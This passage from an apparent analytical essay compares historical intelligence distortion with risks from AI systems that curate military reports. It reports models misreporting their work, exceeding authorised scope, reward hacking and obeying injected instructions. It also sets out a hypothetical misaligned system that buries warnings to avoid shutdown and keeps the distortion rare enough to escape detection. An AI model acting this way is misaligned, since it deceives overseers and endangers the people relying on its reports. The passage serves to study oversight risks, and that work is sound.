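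In October, Willoughby dismissed reports of significant clashes with Chinese forces and described the Chinese units as small and attached to the North Koreans. After a Chinese force ambushed and defeated the US 8th Cavalry Regiment, he accepted that China's army was in Korea but played down its numbers and its ability to fight. China had about 300,000 troops in Korea in late November, on the eve of its main offensive, but according to the US Army's official history, Willoughby's staff put the number at between 40,000 and about 71,000.

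Willoughby also gave warnings. On 15 November, his staff ranked an enemy offensive as the most likely next move and reinforcement from outside Korea as the second. They cited Chinese Nationalist sources who thought China would "throw the book" at the UN forces. Korean War Online suggests that MacArthur may have found such reports puzzling and contradictory. A commander who receives both a grave warning and a reassuring number can choose between them, and on 24 November MacArthur went ahead with an offensive that he hoped would end the war.

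The Harvard Crimson's *Lack of Intelligence* (1951) reported Willoughby's defense. He claimed that he had expected to meet the full force of Communist China but could not count it because reconnaissance flights were limited. The warnings in November partly support him, but the limits on flights do not explain why he dismissed reports in October from units that had already fought Chinese soldiers.

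MacArthur gave Truman his opinion before Willoughby explained away the first clashes, so the belief probably started with MacArthur and Willoughby reinforced it. The Strategy Bridge's *Failure to Communicate* likewise blames intelligence staff who could not separate their reports from their own opinions and their wish to please superiors. But the low count may have had its own effect, because MacArthur could explain away a warning about China's intentions more easily than an estimate of 300,000 soldiers already in front of him.

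MacArthur's saying also describes his relationship with Washington. By keeping other agencies out of his theatre, he gained influence over what the president learned about the war. This influence was limited because officials in Washington wrote many of their own intelligence reports and received repeated warnings that China might intervene, according to Ovodenko (2007). Letting the CIA into Tokyo would not necessarily have made the intelligence more accurate, because in October the CIA also judged that China would probably not intervene that year.

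### Vietnam, 1967

In the spring of 1967, the US military command in Vietnam estimated enemy strength at just under 300,000. This included 100,000 to 120,000 irregulars, a figure the command had left unchanged for some time. CIA analysts, notably Sam Adams, thought captured documents showed 250,000 to 300,000 irregulars.

The two sides held three conferences on the question that year, in Honolulu in February, at CIA headquarters in August and in Saigon in September. They seemed close to agreement early on, but the dispute grew after the command changed the leadership of its intelligence staff, as Blood writes in *Intelligence Drama*.

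By August, the proposed total was 420,000 to 431,000, at least 40 percent more than the 299,000 the command had given the press. General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, objected in a cable: "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months." He expected reporters to draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion from the increase, so he wanted to leave two kinds of village militia out of the estimate.

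There was a reasonable argument for leaving the militia out of the total. Most of them were part-time, poorly armed and unlikely to attack an American base. An estimate of how many troops the enemy could send on an offensive could exclude them, though an estimate of how many people might plant a mine beside a road should include them. But in this passage, Abrams was concerned about the newspapers. Changing the categories could lower the total by more than 100,000 even if the number of enemy fighters stayed the same.

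In Saigon, the CIA's representative accepted the military's numbers on condition that the estimate gave no figure for the irregular forces Adams cared about. Adams called this "rug bazaar bargaining". War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong* reports that the military then cut its numbers again for no obvious reason, and the final count was 208,000. The article quotes a CIA historian who called the result "a rout" of the agency's efforts.

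Adams later accused the military of deliberately underestimating the enemy. In a memorandum about his complaints, the CIA stressed that he had attended the Honolulu conference, helped to draft the estimate and put his views to most of the senior officers responsible for intelligence on the war.

The higher figures had also reached people outside the agency. In September 1966, a senior CIA official told a White House aide that the count of irregulars might be "extremely low". In May 1967, the CIA gave a similar answer to a senior State Department official. Officials could therefore learn about the dispute if they wanted to. The low total influenced readers who saw only the published number, such as reporters and members of Congress, more than it influenced the leaders who ran the war.

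### Iraq, 2002–03

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, after President George W. Bush argued that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Investigators found no stockpiles. In 2005, a commission led by federal judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb reported on how US intelligence had gone wrong. Its report contains some of the best evidence that a daily briefing can mislead the leader who reads it.

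The commission saw a limited sample of the President's Daily Brief, a short set of intelligence items prepared each morning. It judged the briefs, if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced than the longer National Intelligence Estimate that went to Congress. It blamed their "attention-grabbing headlines and drumbeat of repetition", a phrase the White House (2005) later quoted in its own defence. The headlines and repetition gave readers the impression that many reports confirmed one another when there were very few sources.

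The briefs often did not mention the uncertainty behind a judgement, partly because each item had to be short. Some used information from a source the intelligence agencies had already identified as a fabricator. The commission also thought the briefs seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep their readers, above all the president, interested. This resembles Golikov's problem, except that the incentive was to keep a reader's attention rather than to survive.

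#### Pillar's account

Paul Pillar, who coordinated the intelligence agencies' assessments of Iraq, agreed that the agencies had been wrong about the weapons but denied that this error had led to the war. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argued that the administration had disregarded the agencies' expertise and picked unrepresentative pieces of raw intelligence to make its case to the public.

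Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) singles out Pillar's statement that no policymaker in the administration requested an assessment of Iraq from him until a year into the war. An undecided president would presumably have wanted one earlier. Pillar added that if the agencies' work as a whole had any implication for policy, it was to avoid the war or to prepare for a messy aftermath. The Bush administration accepted the agencies' analysis of Iraq's weapons, which supported an invasion, but paid much less attention to their analysis of what would follow.

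Pillar had an interest in this argument, since he was defending his own colleagues. The administration had an interest in blaming faulty intelligence, because a president misled by his briefings is easier to excuse than one who had already made up his mind.

#### Pressure that nobody reported

The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the agencies' assessments, as The New York Sun's *The Robb-Silberman Report* emphasised. But it could not test Pillar's main claim because it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, a limit quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

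Pillar also described an influence that an inquiry into pressure would probably miss. Analysts knew that the administration was heading for war and would welcome some findings more than others. He compared this to a strong wind blowing steadily in one direction, and thought people would naturally bend with it, perhaps without noticing. An analyst influenced in this way could truthfully tell an investigator that nobody had applied pressure. The commission acknowledged that the analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage doubts about Iraq's weapons.

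#### What accurate briefs would have changed

If Pillar is right, Bush would have wanted to invade Iraq even after reading in his daily brief that the agencies had few sources on its weapons and that one of them was a liar. But he also wanted support from Congress, the public and allied governments, and the weapons were his main argument to all of them. According to the commission, the intelligence in the briefs was not "markedly different" from what Congress received, so an honest account of the sources would probably have weakened his case in Congress.

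The faulty intelligence therefore probably did more to make the Iraq war politically possible than to persuade Bush that he wanted it. Johnson had also needed support from Congress after the Gulf of Tonkin. Iraq is weak evidence that a briefer can choose a president's goals, but better evidence that faulty intelligence can remove an obstacle to goals the president already has.

### Central Command and Islamic State, 2014–17

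In 2015, intelligence analysts at US Central Command complained that their superiors were making the campaign against Islamic State look more successful than it was. They described persistent efforts to play down or change reports that questioned the campaign's progress.

Two investigations reached different conclusions. A Joint Task Force of House Republicans reported in 2016 that management changes from mid-2014 had produced intelligence that was too positive and at odds with the judgement of many senior career analysts. It also thought that officials might have relied too much on reports from field commanders, who were in effect assessing their own campaign, according to CNN (2017).

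The Pentagon's inspector general interviewed 120 witnesses and found no "systematic or intentional distortion", as quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report*. He also said that the command's intelligence practices should have been better, and made 29 recommendations. Courthouse News reported that very few witnesses alleged that anyone had falsified an assessment, and that neither they nor the investigators identified a product containing false facts or analysis. Yet half of the 82 analysts interviewed at the command's intelligence centre believed there had been distortion, according to International Business Times' *US War Against ISIS*.

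These findings can all be true. If a supervisor moves a paragraph expressing doubt to the end, asks for more evidence only when the news is bad, or replaces "stalled" with "slowed", the remaining facts may all be correct, and investigators looking for false statements will then find none. The analysts could also have been wrong, since people may mistake ordinary disagreement for distortion when their superiors edit their work. The House investigators' conclusion also calls for some caution, because they all belonged to one party and were examining a campaign run by a president of the other. Neither investigation's main findings show that a commander made a different decision because of the reports.

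### How staff learn what a leader wants

Golikov had seen what happened to Proskurov's career, so Stalin did not have to tell him what to write. Most leaders give weaker signals. They ask follow-up questions about some reports and not others, invite certain officers back, or keep returning a draft until it matches their view. Each of these may be sensible on its own, but together they show a staff which conclusions the leader welcomes.

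This can happen even when a leader rewards people only for being right. The economist Canice Prendergast showed why in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A superior who cannot observe the truth has to judge a subordinate's work partly by comparing it with his own opinion, so a subordinate who can guess that opinion has a reason to report something closer to it. Stronger rewards for good work make this worse, because the superior mistakes agreement for accuracy.

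Suppose an analyst's evidence points to 20 enemy battalions, but the analyst knows the commander expects 10. A report of 20 would look careless, so the analyst reports 15. The commander averages this with his own guess and concludes that there are 12.5. An honest report would have led him to 15. The commander has counted his own opinion twice, once directly and once through the analyst's report. He is also likely to think well of the analyst because their figures were so close.

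### AI systems trained on approval

A language model can learn to please people in a similar way. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy.

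*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. The assistants gave a text better feedback when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The researchers also examined the human choices used in training, and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Training on these choices was not the only cause, since the models already showed some sycophancy beforehand.

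In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users. The company said a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with users, although some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off.

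Users are poorly placed to notice when an AI is flattering them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. Participants in the experiments rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. A headquarters that chose its briefing software by how satisfied the commander was could therefore end up with the most flattering version.

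Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its newest models scored much lower for sycophancy on the company's own tests than a model from earlier that year. Training models to agree less can also do harm if they start to contradict commanders who are right.

These studies mostly concern ordinary users and chat assistants, so they do not show how a military system would behave. But a commander's questions can give a language model cues about what he expects, as when he asks "which reports show that the enemy is withdrawing?" Saved conversations, earlier edits to a summary and the list of critical information requirements would reveal more.

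Detection software normally has no information about the commander's opinions, but it could learn them if engineers retrained it on users' corrections. For example, analysts in a nervous unit might keep changing "unknown" to "hostile". A model trained on those changes would label more vehicles hostile, and the new labels would seem to confirm the unit's fears.

In one respect, an AI system is easier to examine than Golikov was, because nobody could test how he would have briefed a leader who expected an attack. Testers can give a model the same 400 reports twice, once with a user who expects an attack and once with a user who does not, and compare the summaries.

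### A curator with no aim of its own

A flattering curator can greatly change what a commander believes. Suppose a headquarters receives 20 reports. Ten of them each double the odds that the enemy will attack, and the other ten each halve those odds. The reports cancel out, so a commander who reads them all should end with the same estimate he started with.

The curator instead drops half of the reports that disagree with the commander, without the commander knowing. A commander who starts out 60 percent sure of an attack reads ten reports for it and five against, and ends up about 98 percent sure. A commander who starts at 40 percent gets the opposite selection and ends up at about 2 percent. Two officers who disagreed slightly would now give opposite orders, although the full set of reports, ten for and ten against, should not have changed either one's mind.

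The flattering curator pushes each commander further in the direction he already leaned, so a new commander would get a different picture from the same system. In the convoy model, the curator's goal was strikes, and it pushed every commander towards them. The flattering curator has no goal for whether the enemy attacks or what the commander decides, so investigators who searched for a hidden one would not find it. A second AI system would not help much either if its developers had also trained it to please the same commander.

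If a curator favours reports that agree with the commander, an enemy who knows the commander's opinion can exploit it without gaining access to it. The enemy can plant reports that support that opinion, and the curator will put them at the top of the list. German deception similarly reinforced what Stalin already believed. Murphy's book reprints two letters in which Hitler supposedly assured Stalin that the German troops in the east were there to escape British bombing and to prepare an invasion of Britain, though some historians may question whether the letters are genuine.

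## What an AI system with aims of its own could gain by shaping the picture

An AI curator with an aim of its own would push every commander towards whatever served that aim, unlike one that flatters. Staff might mistake this for ordinary error, so it helps to distinguish the possible causes of a distorted picture before asking what such a system could achieve.

### Error, planted aims and acquired aims

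Suppose a model ranks incoming reports, and the commander's staff read only the top 50. A report that enemy engineers are moving bridging equipment is ranked 180th. The model may have misjudged the report. Or a person may have arranged for such reports to rank low. An insider could have altered the training data, a vendor could have built in the preference, or an enemy could have hidden instructions in a document the system would read. It is also possible that training gave the model an aim nobody chose, and that ranking the report low serves that aim.

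There is plenty of evidence of error. The outdated target entry for the school in Minab and the reassigned track number on the *Vincennes* both misled people, and neither involved an AI system with aims of its own. Strong models also still misjudge what is important. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's finding that, in a biology exercise, its Claude Mythos 5.2 model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered most. Intelligence reports are a different subject, but the main job in curating them is also to judge what matters most.

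The evidence on planted aims mostly concerns the opportunity to plant them. An enemy's opportunity is the easiest to measure, because testers can hide instructions in a prompt and count how often a model obeys them. The security company Gray Swan did this with leading models, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A headquarters feeds its software captured documents, intercepted messages and foreign news, so an enemy can try often. If each attempt had an independent 2.3 percent chance of success, an enemy who made 100 attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

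A vendor could give a model a planted loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to favour one person, company or state. In September 2026, a US appeals court accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude because it trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The ruling concerned what a vendor could do, and the court did not dispute another judge's conclusion that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive. Insiders with access to training data would have a similar opportunity, but there is even less public evidence about them.

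The evidence on aims acquired in training comes from tests by developers and governments, and from several real incidents outside the armed forces. It shows that models sometimes misreport their work and go beyond what they are allowed to do. The evidence is much weaker on whether any model has a lasting aim that it would pursue across many tasks.

There is no known case of a fielded military system shaping a commander's picture to serve its own aims. CSIS's detailed account of the Maven Smart System describes none, and neither do the published accounts of the Minab strike. This is limited reassurance, because most of the records are secret and a successful distortion would be hard to recognise.

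### Misreporting and scope violations in current models

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

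The scope violations may have come from the model's persistence more than from a hidden plan. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its limits. A military system with the same fault might query a restricted database because a commander asked for a complete answer.

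Models have also crossed limits outside the laboratory. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into systems including the AI platform Hugging Face, Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum. The agents also targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

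The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. It looked for unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

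Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. In some runs it attacked even though its instructions prohibited anything not listed, and it sometimes took a step after reasoning that the step was outside its limits. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The institute still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

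A newer model can be more honest in one respect and less honest in another. Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, while xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Yet Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own November report described Astra and its sister model Sol as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

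Of these findings, the omission of obstacles is the closest to curation. A model that left out the limits of its own search would mislead a commander in the same way as the summary of the patrol that searched only half a valley.

These habits do not show that a model cares who wins a battle. Training that rewards finished-looking work could teach a model to hide obstacles, whatever the subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz, an independent commentator, tentatively accepts the same rating for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI is less confident about the industry as a whole. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports the company's view that developers have not solved their problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Some developers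 and outside researchers also test whether models can steer people's decisions unnoticed.

### AI against expert persuaders

A system with aims of its own could also try to influence a commander by arguing with him. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities published a large study comparing how well AI and human experts persuaded ordinary participants in online surveys.

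In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), participants rated a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, professional fundraisers raised donations to a charity by 6.6 pence per person out of a possible £1, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

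The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants could barely tell which partners had made false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

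The limit on length matters for a headquarters. Officials often used the language models in Maven to help compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command, according to a source in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. One page has little room for 37 claims. A commander who questions a chat assistant for 15 minutes is in a situation more like that of the participants.

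The effect faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that would do little to protect a commander who has to decide the same afternoon. AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), so a commander's expertise might offer some protection. But the researchers had openly instructed the AI to persuade, and the participants had little at stake. The study is therefore better evidence of how persuasive a model can be than of whether one would try to persuade a commander on its own initiative.

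### Curation compared with formal command

An AI system that shapes the picture has some of a commander's powers and lacks others.

| | Formal command | Shaping the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an action | Can order anything the force is able to do | Has to give the commander a reason to act and hope for the intended response |
| Blocking an action | Can refuse or cancel it | Can keep the need for it from coming up |
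| Choosing the timing | Sets the hour | Can hold a report back or release it at a chosen moment |
| Reliability of the result | Subordinates normally obey | Depends on the commander's reaction and on other sources |
| Visibility of responsibility | The commander's name is on the order | The commander's name is still on the order |

A curator is weakest at starting an action, because it has to give the commander a positive reason to act, as the faulty translation did in the Gulf of Tonkin. Even then, the commander might respond to an alarming report by sending a patrol when the system wanted an air raid. Blocking an action is much easier. In the convoy model, the curator could prevent every strike just by staying silent.

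An AI system that curates the operational picture can usually delay a commander's decision more easily than it can hurry one. It can hold a report for six hours without making a false statement, and the report is still accurate when it arrives. To hurry a decision, the system needs something urgent to show, and a commander who acts on it will soon find out whether it was true.

Responsibility is the only respect in which curating the picture may suit a misaligned AI system better than command would. Software has no authority to issue orders, so staff would notice at once if it did. If it ranks a report 180th, the commander still makes the decision, signs it and defends it afterwards.

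### Delayed warnings in a border crisis

In a hypothetical case, a neighbouring state masses troops and will attack on the morning of the seventh day. The defenders need three days to bring up reserves, so their commander has to call for them by the end of the third day. An AI system sorts 400 reports a day and shows the staff 50 of them. On the first day, 12 of the reports describe field hospitals, fuel dumps and bridging equipment near the border.

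At high alert, this headquarters switches off the AI system and reports by hand. Suppose training has left the system with a tendency to keep its own tasks running. It then benefits if the alert stays low, so it places the 12 reports around 180th in its ranking.

To do this on purpose, the system has to know which reports matter. An army can train for months without field hospitals, so their arrival is a serious sign, and a system good enough to be useful would probably recognise it. The system also has to know that a high alert means it will be switched off. It could learn this from the headquarters' standing orders if it reads them.

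The system then has to predict how the commander will respond. If he would wait for more evidence anyway, it gains nothing by hiding the reports and risks discovery. If bridging equipment is on his list of critical information requirements, the staff will be looking for it, and the system would have to hide it by describing it as "engineer vehicles". His past orders and saved questions would help the system predict his response, but he may never have faced a crisis like this one.

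Staying consistent is harder. An officer may ask the chat assistant about bridging equipment near the border. An honest answer would reveal the reports, and a false one would contradict documents the officer can open. The map may also show the vehicles, since a separate vision model detects them and has no reason to help hide them. A headquarters may also run many copies of the language model at once, without shared memory. Copies with the same training might all make the same choice, but one honest copy would be enough to spoil the plan.

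Finally, the silence has to last three days. After that, the reserves will arrive too late to help the defenders, even if the commander learns the truth. A phone call from border guards, an ally's satellites, or journalists' footage of truck columns could alert the commander sooner. If these sources together have a 20 percent chance of doing so each day, the silence lasts three days about half the time. At 50 percent a day, it lasts that long one time in eight.

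If the system had an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each of the first three tasks, and other sources had the lower chance of raising the alarm, the plan would work about 26 percent of the time. A commander who did not want to call up the reserves could decline to do so. The plan would be much more likely to work if the commander already doubted that an attack was coming and the other sources also relied on the system's display.

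A model that merely undervalues field hospitals would produce the same ranking without predicting what anyone would do or hiding anything. An investigator who later finds the 12 reports ranked 180th should suspect error first, because error is common and requires none of the abilities that the deliberate plan does.

### The same distortion in many headquarters

Commanders often compare what their displays show. If six headquarters see no preparations for an attack, each has some reason to trust its own display, but that reason is weaker if one cause could have produced the same error in all six.

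Suppose six headquarters each have a display that misses 10 percent of real build-ups. If the misses are unrelated, all six will miss the same build-up one time in a million. If instead half of each headquarters' misses come from a fault in a model they all use, all six will miss the same build-up about one time in 20. No headquarters could discover the shared fault from its own record, because its miss rate is 10 percent in both cases.

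Maven gives US commands a shared platform of this kind. According to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), NATO acquired it in March 2025, and MyJoyOnline reports that some allies share intelligence with Washington through it. The separate systems that Maven replaced were slow and awkward to combine, but they were unlikely to all fail in the same way at once.

Headquarters that share a platform can still see different things, because each command has its own data sources, filters and staff. An error in one region's imagery need not affect another's. The danger is greatest in the components they share, such as a detection model that was not trained on a new type of launcher or a language model that tends to leave uncertainty out of summaries.

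Even documents that people write may pass through AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports a US official's statement that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official was describing general office tools, not Maven, and wanted staff to learn a new skill. But if other offices adopt this rule, a commander who asks a human analyst for a second opinion may get one that a language model has already edited.

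A misaligned AI system used at many headquarters could also gain a lot from small distortions. Suppose the same bias changes one decision in 200 at every headquarters, and each makes 20 relevant decisions a month. Each headquarters would make about one altered decision a year, which nobody would be likely to notice, but 50 headquarters would together make about 60.

### The Pentagon's single vendor

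Until 2026, the Pentagon relied on one company for the language models on its classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the Pentagon's dispute with that company. He said he worried that the model might fall behind its competitors. Relying on one model also exposes all its users to the same faults.

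The company was Anthropic, and the dispute was about limits on military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company said that such surveillance violated fundamental rights and that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and phase out its products within six months.

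The government told the courts that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Anthropic argued that its designation as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation for its public statements. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California agreed with Anthropic in August and found that its products were not a meaningful threat to national security.

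On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, applying a different law. The majority held that this law did not require malicious intent and found the Pentagon's concern about refusals reasonable (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require such intent. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

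A commander whose software refuses a request knows at once and can turn to someone else, but if the software complies and leaves something out of the operational picture, he has no reason to look elsewhere. The two sides were arguing about limits that a vendor states openly, which are easier to manage than a preference that nobody has disclosed.

The dispute also shows how hard it can be to remove a model. Michael said on 10 September that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that the Corps said in March it would use Maven without Claude. But several people told the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the Pentagon was still using Claude the week before it announced that it had stopped. Some commands may have switched before others, or the sources may have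 been describing different parts of the system.

A headquarters that found that its only language model was distorting its summaries would face the same problem. It could either keep using a model it no longer trusted or give up the summaries in the middle of a campaign. If a second model were already installed, staff could switch to it at once. They could also give both models the same 400 reports to see what each left out.

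The Pentagon now uses models from several companies, including OpenAI and xAI. This reduces its dependence on any one vendor's training, but the models inside Maven still receive detections and tracks from the same platform, so they all lack whatever it omits. Gray Swan found large differences in how often models reward-hack, which suggests that new vendors also bring new faults, though the military versions may behave differently from the ones it tested.

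### A trail of wrong predictions

There is a good argument that repeated distortion would eventually be detected. A picture of a quiet border implies that nobody is about to attack, and events will show whether that is true. A system that often hides real threats or invents false ones will build up a record of surprises or of expected attacks that never came.

The strength of this argument depends on the number of events counted. Suppose an honest system misses 10 percent of real threats and a distorting one misses 20 percent. A headquarters that faces ten threats a year should expect one miss from the honest system and two from the distorting one. But an honest system would miss two or more in about one year in four, so two misses are weak evidence of distortion. If fifty such headquarters pooled their records for a year, they would have 500 threats to examine and should expect about 50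 misses from an honest system or 100 from a distorting one. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. A shared platform spreads a distortion widely, but it also makes a frequent distortion easier to detect if someone collects the results.

A misaligned AI system could avoid this by distorting the picture only rarely. If it hid five of the 500 threats, the expected number of misses would rise from 50 to about 54 or 55, well within normal variation. But it would have only five opportunities, and would have to recognise them in advance. At the odds in the border case, it would succeed about once, and how much that mattered would depend on which of the five it was.

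The trail is also incomplete when a warning changes what happens next. Suppose the system exaggerates a threat, the commander calls up the reserves, and the neighbouring army goes home. The staff may conclude that the reserves deterred an attack, though the neighbour may never have planned one. They would then record the exaggerated warning as a success, giving the commander more reason to trust the next one.

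## Whether commanders can check the picture

Commanders may realize after years of surprises that their picture is distorted, but a commander about to act on it has to find the error first. Officers have sometimes found such errors in minutes. The best-documented examples come from the Cold War, when American and Soviet warning systems gave false alarms of nuclear attack.

### Nuclear attacks that never happened

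The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a US–Canadian headquarters, combined satellite and radar data and sent warnings to other command centres. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing the computers got into the live display, which showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, White House aide Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the false alarm to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, also received data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no launches. An emergency conference declared the alarm false in less than six minutes.

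Six minutes was barely fast enough, because a president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House official, quoted in National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when he heard that other warning systems had detected nothing. Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

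NORAD never established exactly what had gone wrong. Its commander wrote in a 1980 letter, published by the National Security Archive, that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault. Officers could reject the picture without understanding the fault because they had other data to compare it with. Staff could check an AI system in the same way, even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

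The second alarm had a simpler cause, a faulty chip worth less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a count of incoming missiles, normally all zeros, and these messages also tested the lines. On 3 June 1980, the chip began turning some of the zeros into twos. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, then 200, and later 2,020.

The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, explains that NORAD's screen received its data by a different route and never showed the false counts. The sensor readings, shown on the same boards as those counts, were blank, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start.

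It still took 32 minutes to end the conference the alarm had set off. A timeline in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) puts NORAD's first all-clear about three minutes after the first false reading. By then, Strategic Air Command had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Twenty-one minutes after the all-clear, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert level, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

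According to the timeline, the delay happened largely because the checklists had no entry for a display that nobody trusted. It adds that if the screen had shown an AI-made assessment instead of a count, calling NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the assessment was made either.

NORAD installed software to catch the error, but the fault returned three days later and the software did not detect it immediately. The bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter he also wanted to keep repeated false alarms from leading people to ignore a real one.

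The sensors were blank partly by luck. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a congressional auditors' report, lists an alert on 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed. The Soviet Union had fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, real sensor readings would have seemed to support the false count.

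The third alarm was Soviet. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new satellites. His screen showed five American launches with the highest level of reliability, and his instructions were to go by the computer, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). He reported a malfunction instead. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), he decided less than five minutes after the alarm began.

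In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain that Petrov reasoned nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. They think sunlight reflected from high clouds triggered the satellite's sensors.

Petrov also knew that other operators had seen no missiles. The BBC calls them satellite radar specialists, while Russia Matters refers to ground radars. Ground radars would have been little help that early, because they could give at most 15 minutes' warning and the satellites were meant to give about 30. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50 and said he was certain it was false only after 23 minutes, when no missile had landed. Commanders above him would also have assessed the alarm, so it is unlikely that he alone prevented a war.

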